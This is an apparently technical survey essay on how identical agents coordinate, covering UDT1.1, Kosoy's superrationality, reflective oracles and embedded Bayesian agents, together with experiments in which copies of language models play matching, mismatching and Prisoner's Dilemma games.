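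The second description seems closer to what Dai changed, and a variant of the numbered game supports it. Suppose both copies prefer "1 takes A, 2 takes B" to the reverse. There is then one best map, so there is no tie to break, but UDT1 still can't prove what follows from copy 1 returning A. UDT1.1 can, because each map it considers specifies what both copies do. It also happens to select an equilibrium, since the best map is the best equilibrium when everyone shares a payoff.

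That last step doesn't help agents who want different things. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats it as an open problem how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, or imagine doing so, until they learn what to expect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leads to mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium even with correlated signals.

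### Extending superrationality to asymmetric games

Superrational players in a symmetric dilemma cooperate because they expect to choose alike, but most games are not symmetric. *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) was an early attempt to extend superrationality to asymmetric games. Kosoy later proposed looking for "local" symmetries, which can exist even when the game as a whole has no symmetry.

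The proposal loosens symmetry to require only that the players' rankings of outcomes correspond, so multiplying one player's payoffs by 100 doesn't break it. It solves a game by combining three steps. If only one player has a real choice, that player takes the best option. If some players are symmetric, they merge into a single player who chooses for all of them and receives their average payoff. If neither step applies, one may sort each player's options into groups, solve the smaller game within each combination of groups, and then solve the game of choosing between groups. Among the solutions this allows, Kosoy prefers those that make the most use of symmetry.

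For example, suppose Player 1 can leave instead of playing a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 leaves** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

The players have different numbers of options, so they can't exchange places. But if we group "cooperate" and "defect" together as "stay", the game within that group is an ordinary symmetric dilemma. The players merge, compare 3 each for cooperating with 1 each for defecting, and cooperate. Only Player 1 still has a choice, between 3 for staying and 2 for leaving, so Player 1 stays. In the game's pure Nash equilibrium, by contrast, Player 1 expects Player 2 to defect and so leaves, getting 2.

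Kosoy's method also makes both drivers swerve in chicken, and it guarantees each player at least the payoff that player could secure with a definite choice. So far it covers only definite choices, with coin tosses added as extra options.

This approach fails in the matching game. One symmetry exchanges the players and pairs heads with heads, so the merged player can choose between the two outcomes in which they match. Another pairs one player's heads with the other's tails, so the merged player can choose only between the two outcomes in which they differ and get nothing. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either pairing, and Kosoy says that every outcome of the game is a solution, including the two in which the players get nothing. Kosoy expects that randomising, repeated play and some further restriction on the symmetries would bring the players close to the best payoff, but has left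 this for later work.

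## How do theories of embedded agents represent players?

Kosoy's method, like a payoff table, starts with a list of players. An embedded agent has no such list and must find the other players among everything else in its environment because, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) write in *Reflective Oracles*, players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They and later theorists have tried to derive game theory from agents that reason about a single world that happens to contain other agents.

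### Agents that simulate each other

In Matching Pennies, Player 1 wants the two choices to match and Player 2 wants them to differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. They can't both predict each other correctly. If Player 1 is going to choose heads, Player 2 foresees this and chooses tails, but then Player 1 foresees that and chooses tails too. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

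A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent that uses the oracle is no longer an ordinary program.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano therefore define a reflective oracle, which answers queries about programs that can consult that same oracle. A query is whether some program $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

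Letting the oracle answer at random removes the paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is when the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rule for all such questions at once.

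An agent with this oracle can choose between options 0 and 1 without simulating anybody. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that would result if the agent's output were replaced by 1 or by 0 and the rest of the world ran as usual. The agent writes down a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

The overall probability that $E$ returns 1 exceeds 1/2 exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff. So the agent asks the oracle whether $E$ returns 1 more than half the time, and uses the answer as its choice. The other agents do the same, and since each asks only one question, nothing runs forever.

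If every agent chooses this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each agent picks its better option given how the others behave and randomises only if the two are equally good. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues show that for any Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The randomness in a mixed strategy comes from the oracle, which is a new answer to the old question of what that randomness represents.

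Conversely, they can build an oracle from the equilibria of a large game. For this they need "copy players", each of which must use the same mixed strategy as a main player but make its own random draws. The copy players don't share a program with the main player, so the payoffs must make their strategies match. Each copy player wins by matching an auxiliary player. The auxiliary player wins by choosing 0 when the main player chooses 0 and the copy player chooses 1, or by choosing 1 when the main player chooses 1 and the copy player chooses 0.

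Let the main player choose 1 with probability $s$ and the copy player with probability $t$. The auxiliary player expects $(1-s)t$ from choosing 0 and $s(1-t)$ from choosing 1. If $t$ were larger than $s$, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would then do the same, so $t$ would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that $t$ is larger than $s$. Similar reasoning rules out a smaller $t$, so $t = s$ in equilibrium.

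### Two oracle machines in the penny games

We can derive from these definitions what two copies with a reflective oracle can do in the matching and mismatching games. The derivation depends on Fallenstein and colleagues' assumption that separate calls to the oracle are independent even when the query is the same.

Suppose first that the copies have no player numbers. They run the same program, so they ask about the same $E$. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle's answer is heads. In the mismatching game, heads wins with probability $1-q$ and tails with probability $q$, so $E$ returns 1 with probability

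$$\frac{(1-q)-q+1}{2}=1-q.$$

If $q$ is below 1/2, then $1-q$ is above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer heads, which makes $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer tails, which makes $q$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ is 1/2. Each copy calls the oracle separately, so the copies get different answers half the time.

In the matching game, the same calculation gives $q$ instead of $1-q$. The values $q = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$ are all consistent, so the copies win either every time or half the time, depending on the oracle.

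If the copies have the numbers 1 and 2, they ask about different programs, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the oracle may answer heads with different probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. In the mismatching game, $E_1$ returns 1 with probability $1-q_2$ and $E_2$ with probability $1-q_1$. This game has three consistent solutions: Copy 1 takes heads and Copy 2 takes tails, they do the reverse, or both toss fair coins.

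| Chance of winning | Matching game | Mismatching game |
|---|---|---|
| No player numbers | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player numbers | 1 or 1/2 | 1 or 1/2 |

Giving the copies player numbers makes it possible for them to succeed with certainty, but they also need an oracle whose answers act as a convention for which copy chooses heads.

The derivation also qualifies the result that every Nash equilibrium has its own oracle. That result holds only if the agents ask the oracle different questions, but a trivial difference in their code is enough. If one copy's code contained an extra line that did nothing, its question would be about a different program, and the oracle could lead the two copies to choose different options even though their programs are otherwise equivalent.

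These agents are causal reasoners, so two of them defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if they share a program.

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, describes a correlated version in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*. An entire oracle, with one fixed answer to each question, is drawn at random before play begins. Each answer must be correct given what it reveals about the rest of the oracle. The resulting choices correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria, whereas ordinary reflective oracles yield Nash equilibria.

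One advantage of Taylor's oracle distributions is that any mixture of two of them is also valid. Ordinary reflective oracles lack this property. For example, if a program queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 at least half the time, and returns 1 if the answer is yes, it can return 1 only with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

If the copies in the mismatching game are numbered, Taylor's version can coordinate them like a traffic light, by drawing "1 takes heads" half the time and "2 takes heads" the other half. Copies without numbers can't use it, because each would have to ask what is best against a player whose choice is the answer to that same question. Taylor excludes questions that depend on their own answers because they would bring back the liar paradox.

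### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent with a reflective oracle can reason about a world that contains other agents, but it still treats its own choice as something it inserts into that world from outside. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has beliefs about which universe it lives in. They define a universe as something that assigns a probability to every sequence of the agent's actions and observations, so it describes the agent as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its next action in the same way as its next observation, and learns from both.

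Suppose, in an example adapted from one of theirs, that an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. The agent and another player each choose heads with probability 0.9 in universe A and 0.1 in universe B. Within each universe, their choices are independent.

The agent now considers choosing heads. Heads is nine times as likely in universe A as in B, so choosing it would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9. The other player would then choose heads with probability

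$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

An agent that learns only from observations would still think the two universes equally likely and predict heads with probability 0.5. The players don't influence each other in either universe. The embedded agent links the players' choices only because it is unsure what kind of agent it is, and its own action is evidence about that.

It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to these conditional predictions, which makes it an evidential reasoner. Meulemans and colleagues call the result an embedded best response.

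They measure how closely an agent's beliefs tie it to its surroundings by the mutual information between its policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$, which includes the other players:

$$I(\pi;\nu)=\sum_{\pi,\nu}w(\pi,\nu)\,\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w$ is the agent's prior probability. They call this the average degree of functional similarity. It is zero if learning its own policy would tell the agent nothing about its environment. In the example it is one bit, because the agent's own policy would reveal which universe it is in. If the agent instead thought that the other player was a copy with probability 1/2 and otherwise had one of the two policies at random, it would be about 0.19 bits.

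The name "similarity" is a little misleading, because an agent that is certain the other player's policy is the reverse of its own also has one full bit of it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the quantity strictly measures how coupled the agent's beliefs are, and that the coupling could be to dissimilar agents. This matters a great deal in the penny games, because a player wants a partner like itself in one game and one opposite to itself in the other.

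An agent can have reason to hold coupled beliefs because agents can resemble each other, either through a common origin, like two AIs built from the same base model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues add that a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions will favour copies. They prove that Solomonoff's prior, the standard formal version of this preference, always makes the mutual information positive.

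They also prove that, on average, an agent with coupled beliefs predicts at least as well as one that starts from the same beliefs about itself and its environment but treats the two as independent. The average uses the coupled agent's own prior, so the result shows that this agent should expect to predict at least as well. It might predict worse in a world where similar-looking agents behaved differently.

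### Finding out that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other having an independently drawn policy. They are in fact copies, with the same prior and the same tie-breaking rule, so they always make the same choice, but they have to discover this.

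Suppose both agents have defected so far, and each now gives probability $p$ to the other being a copy. Cooperating rather than defecting would raise an agent's estimate of the chance that the other cooperates by exactly $p$. The other's cooperation adds 2 to an agent's payoff, and the agent's own cooperation lowers it by 1 whatever the other does. So the agent cooperates if $2p > 1$, that is, if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

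A long run of identical choices is what one would expect from copies and would be a coincidence between strangers. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect for the first $k$ rounds of mutual defection. After $k$ such rounds,

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

An agent that starts with $\alpha = 0.2$ defects until $m_k$ falls below 1/4, and then cooperates forever. If policies that never stop defecting make up a quarter of the prior, $m_k$ never gets that low and the agents defect forever. Two pairs of copies could therefore behave differently in the same game just because they started with different beliefs about how common copies are.

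An agent that left itself out of its model of the world could also cooperate if it gave enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues show that the threshold is the same. But this agent would be wrong about cause and effect, and they think the preference for simple universes gives it much less reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate their theory with Prisoner's Dilemmas, but we can also work out how the same agents would play a repeated game that rewards mismatching. They again have the same beliefs, history and tie-breaking rule, so they make the same choice and lose every round. Learning doesn't help them. If a stranger would choose heads with probability $h$, heads appears to win with probability $(1-p)(1-h)$ and tails with probability $(1-p)h$, and both probabilities fall towards zero as $p$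 approaches 1.

The agent also sees no point in tossing a coin. It values each option by what choosing it would reveal about the other player, and it values a mixed policy as the average of its options, so if both options look worthless, any mixture of them does too. An agent that asked what adopting a *policy* would reveal could see that copies with separate coins win half the time. Meulemans and colleagues mention such a policy-level evidential theory but set it aside because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and less like current prediction models.

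### Three kinds of equilibrium in one dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium to describe where embedded agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy must be an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for what happens.

An agent that is certain to cooperate has no well-defined belief about what would happen if it defected, because that belief would be conditional on an event with probability zero. The definition solves this by taking a limit. For example, suppose a twin believes that both twins cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the twin believes that if it defected, the other would too. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, this belief stays the same and mutual cooperation becomes certain.

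In a subjective equilibrium, agents can fill the gap in different ways. An embedded equilibrium makes them use a common "dependency distribution" $q$. If $v$ is the distribution of choices that the actual policies produce, an agent considering option $a$ expects the other player to choose $b$ with probability

$$\begin{cases} v(b\mid a) & \text{if the agent sometimes chooses } a,\\ q(b\mid a) & \text{if it never does.}\end{cases}$$

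The distribution $q$ covers a set of allowed universes, which must include the actual universe. The set expresses constraints imposed by nature, such as genetic kinship, or by a designer, such as a rule that a program must play against itself. If $q$ treats the other players' policies as fixed, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

Both concepts draw on the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed earlier. Spohn's definition starts from a joint probability distribution over all players' choices, which need not be independent of each other. Every choice with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff available to the player, where each choice's expected payoff is conditional on the player making it.

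The four concepts give different results in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. In the last row, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two unequal outcomes has probability 1/8.

| | Nash | Subjective embedded | Embedded, if $q$ treats the players as copies | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | yes | yes | no | yes |
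| Both cooperate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Partly correlated choices | no | no | no | yes |

Mutual defection is a subjective embedded equilibrium because each player may believe that the other will defect regardless. It fails the embedded test when the players are copies, because a player who considers cooperating must suppose that its copy would cooperate too, and mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

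With the partly correlated choices, a player who cooperates meets cooperation 3/4 of the time and expects 1.5. A player who defects meets cooperation 1/4 of the time and also expects $\frac14\times3+\frac34\times1=1.5$. Both choices have the same expected payoff, so Spohn's condition holds. Two players who choose independently can't produce this pattern. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a device that privately recommends choices can turn any dependency equilibrium into a correlated version of an embedded equilibrium. Unlike in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, a player who disobeys a recommendation expects a different payoff because disobeying is evidence about what the other player does.

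Under the definition of embedded equilibrium, twins who always cooperate are in equilibrium, but twins who each cooperate with probability 0.99, drawing independently, are not. This is odd, because the twins' policies are just as closely tied in both cases. The difference arises because the definition uses $q$ only for options that a player never takes. When each twin sometimes defects, the definition uses the actual frequencies instead. The twins' choices are independent under those frequencies, so defecting gives a twin 1 more than cooperating.

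In the mismatching game, the definitions allow equilibria in which copies always lose. If both choose heads and each believes that its copy would switch whenever it did, neither has a reason to switch, and they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium with a payoff of zero. With the dependency distribution that Meulemans and colleagues use for twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both choosing heads is also an embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could switch alone would win. The copies can also be in an embedded equilibrium if each tosses its own coin, in which case they win half the time.

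One player taking heads and the other taking tails is a Nash equilibrium, but copies without numbers can't reach it. The definition handles this correctly if the analyst allows only universes in which both players have the same policy. The analyst can thus use the set of allowed universes to represent physical facts that a payoff table omits. The theory doesn't supply those facts, so the analyst has to know that the players are copies and restrict the set accordingly.

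### What the agents need in order to learn

The main convergence theorem concerns repeated games in which everyone sees all past choices. If the agents' beliefs meet two conditions, then for any tolerance $\epsilon$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\epsilon$, the rest of the game is within $\epsilon$ of a subjective embedded equilibrium, meaning that each agent best-responds to its beliefs and its predictions differ from the truth by at most $\epsilon$. If the agents also share the same prior, as copies do, their behaviour comes close to an embedded equilibrium with respect to some dependency distribution.

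One condition is a "grain of uncertainty", which means that an agent never gives probability zero to any finite sequence of actions and observations. The other, a "grain of truth", is much harder to meet. It requires the agent to start by giving positive probability to the universe it actually lives in.

That universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its beliefs. If the agent's hypotheses omit its actual policy and a theorist adds it, the agent's beliefs change, and its policy may change to another one that the hypotheses omit. With two agents, correcting one agent's hypotheses can also change its policy to one that the other agent's hypotheses omit. The theorist therefore needs a set of hypotheses that already includes every agent that would reason with that set.

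Reflective oracles can provide one, because programs that consult an oracle can describe other programs that consult it too. Meulemans and colleagues extend this solution to agents that predict themselves. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts by averaging over programs that may in turn consult the inductor. It stays closer to Solomonoff's original theory, but every agent that uses it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

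An ordinary computer can't run either construction exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program could produce a series of guesses that converges on such an oracle's behaviour, though it might never be possible to tell how close the guesses are. The same paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. The assumption seems easiest to justify for copies, since a program that approximates an oracle will approximate the same one wherever it runs.

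Even agents with a grain of truth may learn very little if they don't know the payoffs. An agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be a disaster, so it never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this more general setting, *any* combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. This equilibrium concept therefore rules out almost nothing by itself, and the agents' behavior depends on their priors and on how much they explore.

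### From ideal agents to foundation models

A language model predicts the next token in a transcript, whether that token belongs to its own action or to somebody's reply. In this respect it is closer to an embedded Bayesian agent than to AIXI, though it is far from an ideal reasoner. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to agents powered by foundation models, large models such as those behind AI chatbots. When these agents chose by optimal planning in simple social dilemmas, they consistently settled into stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does and then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence about the partner.

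Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate and found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. The two findings may be compatible. In the repeated dilemma described above, agents defect at first if they have a modest prior probability of facing a copy, and they cooperate only after a record of matching choices, which a single-shot game can't provide. Planning may also have a separate effect.

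Cooperation can also have causes unrelated to similarity, so experiments that vary the similarity itself are needed to isolate its effect. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, reports that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose policy correlates with their own as with a correlated copy. This fits the theory well, since an embedded agent cares about what its choice predicts, regardless of who the other player is. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models vary drastically in how they use information about similarity, so one theory is unlikely to describe them all.

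### Is "agent" the right unit?

In theories of embedded Bayesian agents, each body still counts as one agent, even if the agents' beliefs link them. John Wentworth suggests in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* that this may be the wrong way to count agents. When we call running code an agent, we summarise its loops, function calls and arithmetic as "this output maximises that objective". Wentworth asks when such a summary is valid.

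An astronomer can treat a distant star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum, because the churning of plasma inside one star is roughly independent of the churning inside another once those quantities are known. In general, an abstraction works if the details it leaves out of one part are independent of those it leaves out of another.

Two instances of the same program fail this test. Drawing a box around one instance and keeping only its objective discards the details of how it calculates, but those details carry information about the other instance, which calculates in exactly the same way. Drawing the box around both instances and their common source code avoids this problem, because the box then contains one abstract agent making one choice that appears in two places. Functional decision theory supports a similar conclusion through claims about what an agent should do, whereas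 Wentworth hopes to reach it by asking only which descriptions are accurate.

A reader objected that a calculation of the Sun's path stays valid even if two other stars happen to be identical. Wentworth agreed that a coincidental match, such as two dice both showing a four, is harmless. The abstraction fails when the details are systematically related, so that we can learn about one instance by studying the other.

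Wentworth also describes some "huge glaring holes" in the argument. The payoffs in a game depend only on what the two instances do, and not on how they calculate it, so it isn't obvious why a leak in the discarded details should matter to the instances. Wentworth's tentative answer is that an agent doesn't know in advance what it will do, so it can learn something about the other instance's behaviour from the shared details. But Wentworth is not satisfied with this answer and calls the situation "honestly kind of embarrassing". Another difficulty is that the test would put agents in separate boxes if they behave alike through convergent evolution but have nothing in common inside.

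In the mismatching game, one choice made for both instances can't make them differ unless something distinguishes them. Wentworth notes that randomising may be necessary to make the details of one instance independent of the other's, so that separate boxes become valid again. Separate coins make the results of the tosses independent, but the instances still share the calculation that determined whether to toss a coin and how to weight it. It therefore seems more accurate to describe them as one chooser of policies with two independent sources of randomness.

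### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist would object to an earlier step in the embedded agent's reasoning. In a repeated game, the players' simultaneous choices are independent in every universe the agent considers possible. With the payoffs above, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in each of these universes. An agent that cooperates therefore takes an action it knows is worse whichever universe it is in. It does so because cooperating is evidence that it is in a more favorable universe, even though its action can't affect which universe it is in.

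Meulemans and colleagues describe a causal version of their agent, which updates its beliefs on what it observes but not on the action it is considering. This version would defect against its twin. They accept that the evidential agent acts as though its actions decided which universe it lives in. If the evidential agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, its expectations come true in the long run, so an agent that expects its twin to cooperate when it cooperates will see the twin do so.

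This shows that the agent's beliefs about what happens are accurate, but the causal theorist already accepts that twins choose alike. The dispute is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and no record of play can settle it. If the players are deterministic copies, no possible history has one cooperating and the other defecting, so the "1 more" can refer only to what the payoff rule would have awarded.

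Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. A causal theorist could agree that the first is a reason for a designer to want evidential agents, while the second is a reason to expect that we will get them.

Neither reason applies to the mismatching game. There, the causal agents with a reflective oracle win half the time, because every definite prediction about themselves is inconsistent and the oracle must randomise. The evidential copies with a fixed rule for breaking ties predict each other perfectly and never win.

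## Do copies of AI models behave this way?

Two instances of a language model run the same program, but in most experiments they are not exact duplicates. They have the same weights and usually the same prompt, and each samples its words with its own random numbers. They are like two copies with separate coins. If a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$, two instances that answer separately agree with probability

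$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

The probability that two copies independently give the same answer is 1 if the model always gives the same answer, and it can't fall below $1/n$ if there are $n$ possible answers. This lower limit follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can show how close models come to it. If a pair's probability of matching is below $1/n$, the two must have had different inputs or different programs.

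### Naming a city or a colour

Ballestero and colleagues, who also analysed the matching and mismatching games without labels, asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, each calling for any example of something, such as a city, colour, flower or positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to give the same answer as a partner of the same kind, and the rest had to give a different one. People could earn a \$1 bonus, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, in separate conversations.

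The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same:

| | Just pick | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Instances of different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models adjusted to the task, as people did. When they only had to pick a number, they chose 1 in 5.8% of their answers, compared with 78.8% when they had to match. Unlike the picking prompt, the prompts for matching and differing also told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt for 14 of the models, agreement between instances fell from 57% to 45%, so the reward for matching probably had a larger effect than the table suggests.

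The average agreement rate of 27% is slightly higher than two instances would get by each picking at random from four answers. It falls to about 23% without Gemma 3 27B, whose instances agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, slightly more often than when they were supposed to match. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 11%.

People did better than every model at giving different answers, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models played against copies of themselves and no person did. Pairs of different models are a closer parallel. They gave the same answer only 8% of the time, which removes most of the gap between models and people. In the matching task, however, pairs of different models did 20 percentage points worse than pairs of copies.

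Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to show why differences between AI agents can matter. Two firms each use an agent to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and each agent can concentrate on CVs or on letters. If the agents read different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the figure is 69%. This is a mismatching game with two options, so copies that differ only in having separate coins could get the better result at most half the time.

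### Why do the instances keep colliding?

The models generally understood the task. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify the models' written reasoning, and when the instances had to differ, the most common strategy was to look for an obscure answer. This is sensible when the other player is a stranger, but a copy that searches in the same way tends to find the same answer. In this condition, 20% of the shapes that models named were pentagons.

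The models also had many valid answers to choose from. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of them to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for questions with fewer, such as months of the year, and then to choose one at random. Two instances that both did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models had simply tried to differ. Choosing evenly from such lists would give about 2% agreement, so the models were still poor at randomising, but they were capable of a better method than the one they had used when simply trying to differ.

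When one instance used the list and the other answered in the usual way, they agreed only 4% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from giving the two instances different procedures, which also breaks the symmetry.

Ballestero and colleagues could test ten models at both temperature extremes. In these models, the lowest temperature raised agreement in all three tasks and the highest lowered it, as one would expect for copies with separate random draws. Raising the temperature therefore helps instances to differ but makes it harder for them to match. Even at the extremes, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

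In the main experiment, the prompt described the partner as another language model. Describing the partner as an identical copy instead raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and lowered it by 2.0 in the differing task. The small effect on matching is unsurprising, since copies match because they are alike, whether or not they are told so. Being told should be more useful in the differing task, because it gives an instance a reason to randomise rather than search for something obscure. The instances wrote more about randomising, but their answers barely changed.

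Giving each instance the age, occupation and other traits of a real participant made the models behave more like people, but instances of the same model still collided more often than people did.

Matching can also fail if the instances rely on a cue they don't share. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice matching questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with the answers in random order. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option, which is a good rule only if both players see the options in the same order.

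### Did the players know who they were?

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models. In every prompt, they told the model that the other players were running the same model. Two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were large commercial models that run on their developers' servers. The other eleven were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

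In the two-player games, each instance received the payoff table and returned a probability for every option, and the experimenters calculated the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. A model could choose a fair coin toss by giving two options equal probabilities, so its own ability to randomise didn't matter.

The score compares the average payoff $a$ with three benchmarks: the worst symmetric equilibrium $N$, the best cell in the table $O$, and the worst cell $W$:

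$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a\ge N,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a<N.\end{cases}$$

In the mismatching penny game, $N$ is 1/2, $O$ is 1 and $W$ is 0. The score is therefore −1 if the instances always choose the same option, 0 if both toss fair coins, and 1 if they always differ.

The two commercial models did well in the mismatching games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, averaged over games with two to ten options. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, which means they won roughly half as often as they would have by choosing evenly. Many of the same models did well in games that reward matching. Size didn't explain the differences among the open models.

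The commercial models may have broken the symmetry by reasoning alone, but not if the prompts told each instance which player it was. Sinishaw and colleagues don't print the prompts. They write that they queried the instances "as Players 1 and 2", but also that the agents had no "player index to break the tie".

The scores provide some evidence. In the two-option game, two instances given the same prompt and sampled separately choose different options at most half the time on average, so their average score can't exceed 0.

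The limit is higher with more options because the scoring rule measures gains and losses on different scales. Suppose each instance puts all its probability on one of ten options, chosen at random. They choose different options nine times in ten, scoring 1, and the same option one time in ten, scoring −1. Their average score is 0.8, although their average payoff only equals that of the symmetric equilibrium. With $k$ options, two instances with the same prompt can average at most $1-2/k$. Over games with two to ten options, this limit averages about 0.57.

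A score of 0.86 is well above that. If the games paid 1 for differing and 0 for matching, identical prompts could hardly have produced it, so the instances' prompts almost certainly differed, most likely by a player number. On this reading, the commercial models used their numbers to divide the options, which is the easy version of the problem, while the open models also had numbers but mostly failed to use them. That would be a real difference in ability, though Sinishaw and colleagues warn that the two groups also differed in how they were run and in the number of trials.

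The open models also played games between two teams of two or three interchangeable agents. With two options, a few models did better than the symmetric equilibrium in several kinds of game. With three options, most models did worse than it in nearly every kind. Sinishaw and colleagues left the commercial models out of these games because of the cost.

### Giving agents roles

A player number helps only if both copies apply the same rule to it. Yuan and colleagues, who proved in *Theory of Scene* how often agents with one policy can differ, also tested this with teams of language models. Two instances of Qwen3.5-35B must take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps. They choose at the same time and can't send messages, but they see the results of earlier steps. In one version, an agent takes a target only if the other chooses a different one. In another, both must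 choose the same target to take it. A third version mixes these two rules.

The prompts called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower". With ordinary reasoning at temperature zero, the agents never finished the version in which they had to divide the targets. The names distinguished the agents but didn't indicate which target each should take. Both went for the target that stood out most, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

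Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped only somewhat, because copies that make the same prediction and avoid that choice still collide. When the agents had to divide the targets, they predicted each other correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing more of the partner's past choices didn't improve their accuracy. When they had to choose the same target, their predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but agents that made no predictions did better. Averaged over the three versions, the predicting agents finished 71.1% of their games.

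Yuan and colleagues instead have each agent work out from the shared scene whether a target needs one agent or both, derive a division of labour for the whole team, and only then take the part for its own role. This raised success to 99.6%. The method is much like Wei Dai's UDT1.1. The division of labour corresponds to the map that both copies choose before looking up their own parts.

Yuan and colleagues then kept this method fixed and changed only what distinguished the two agents. At temperature zero, the success rates were:

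| Difference between the prompts | Must divide the targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

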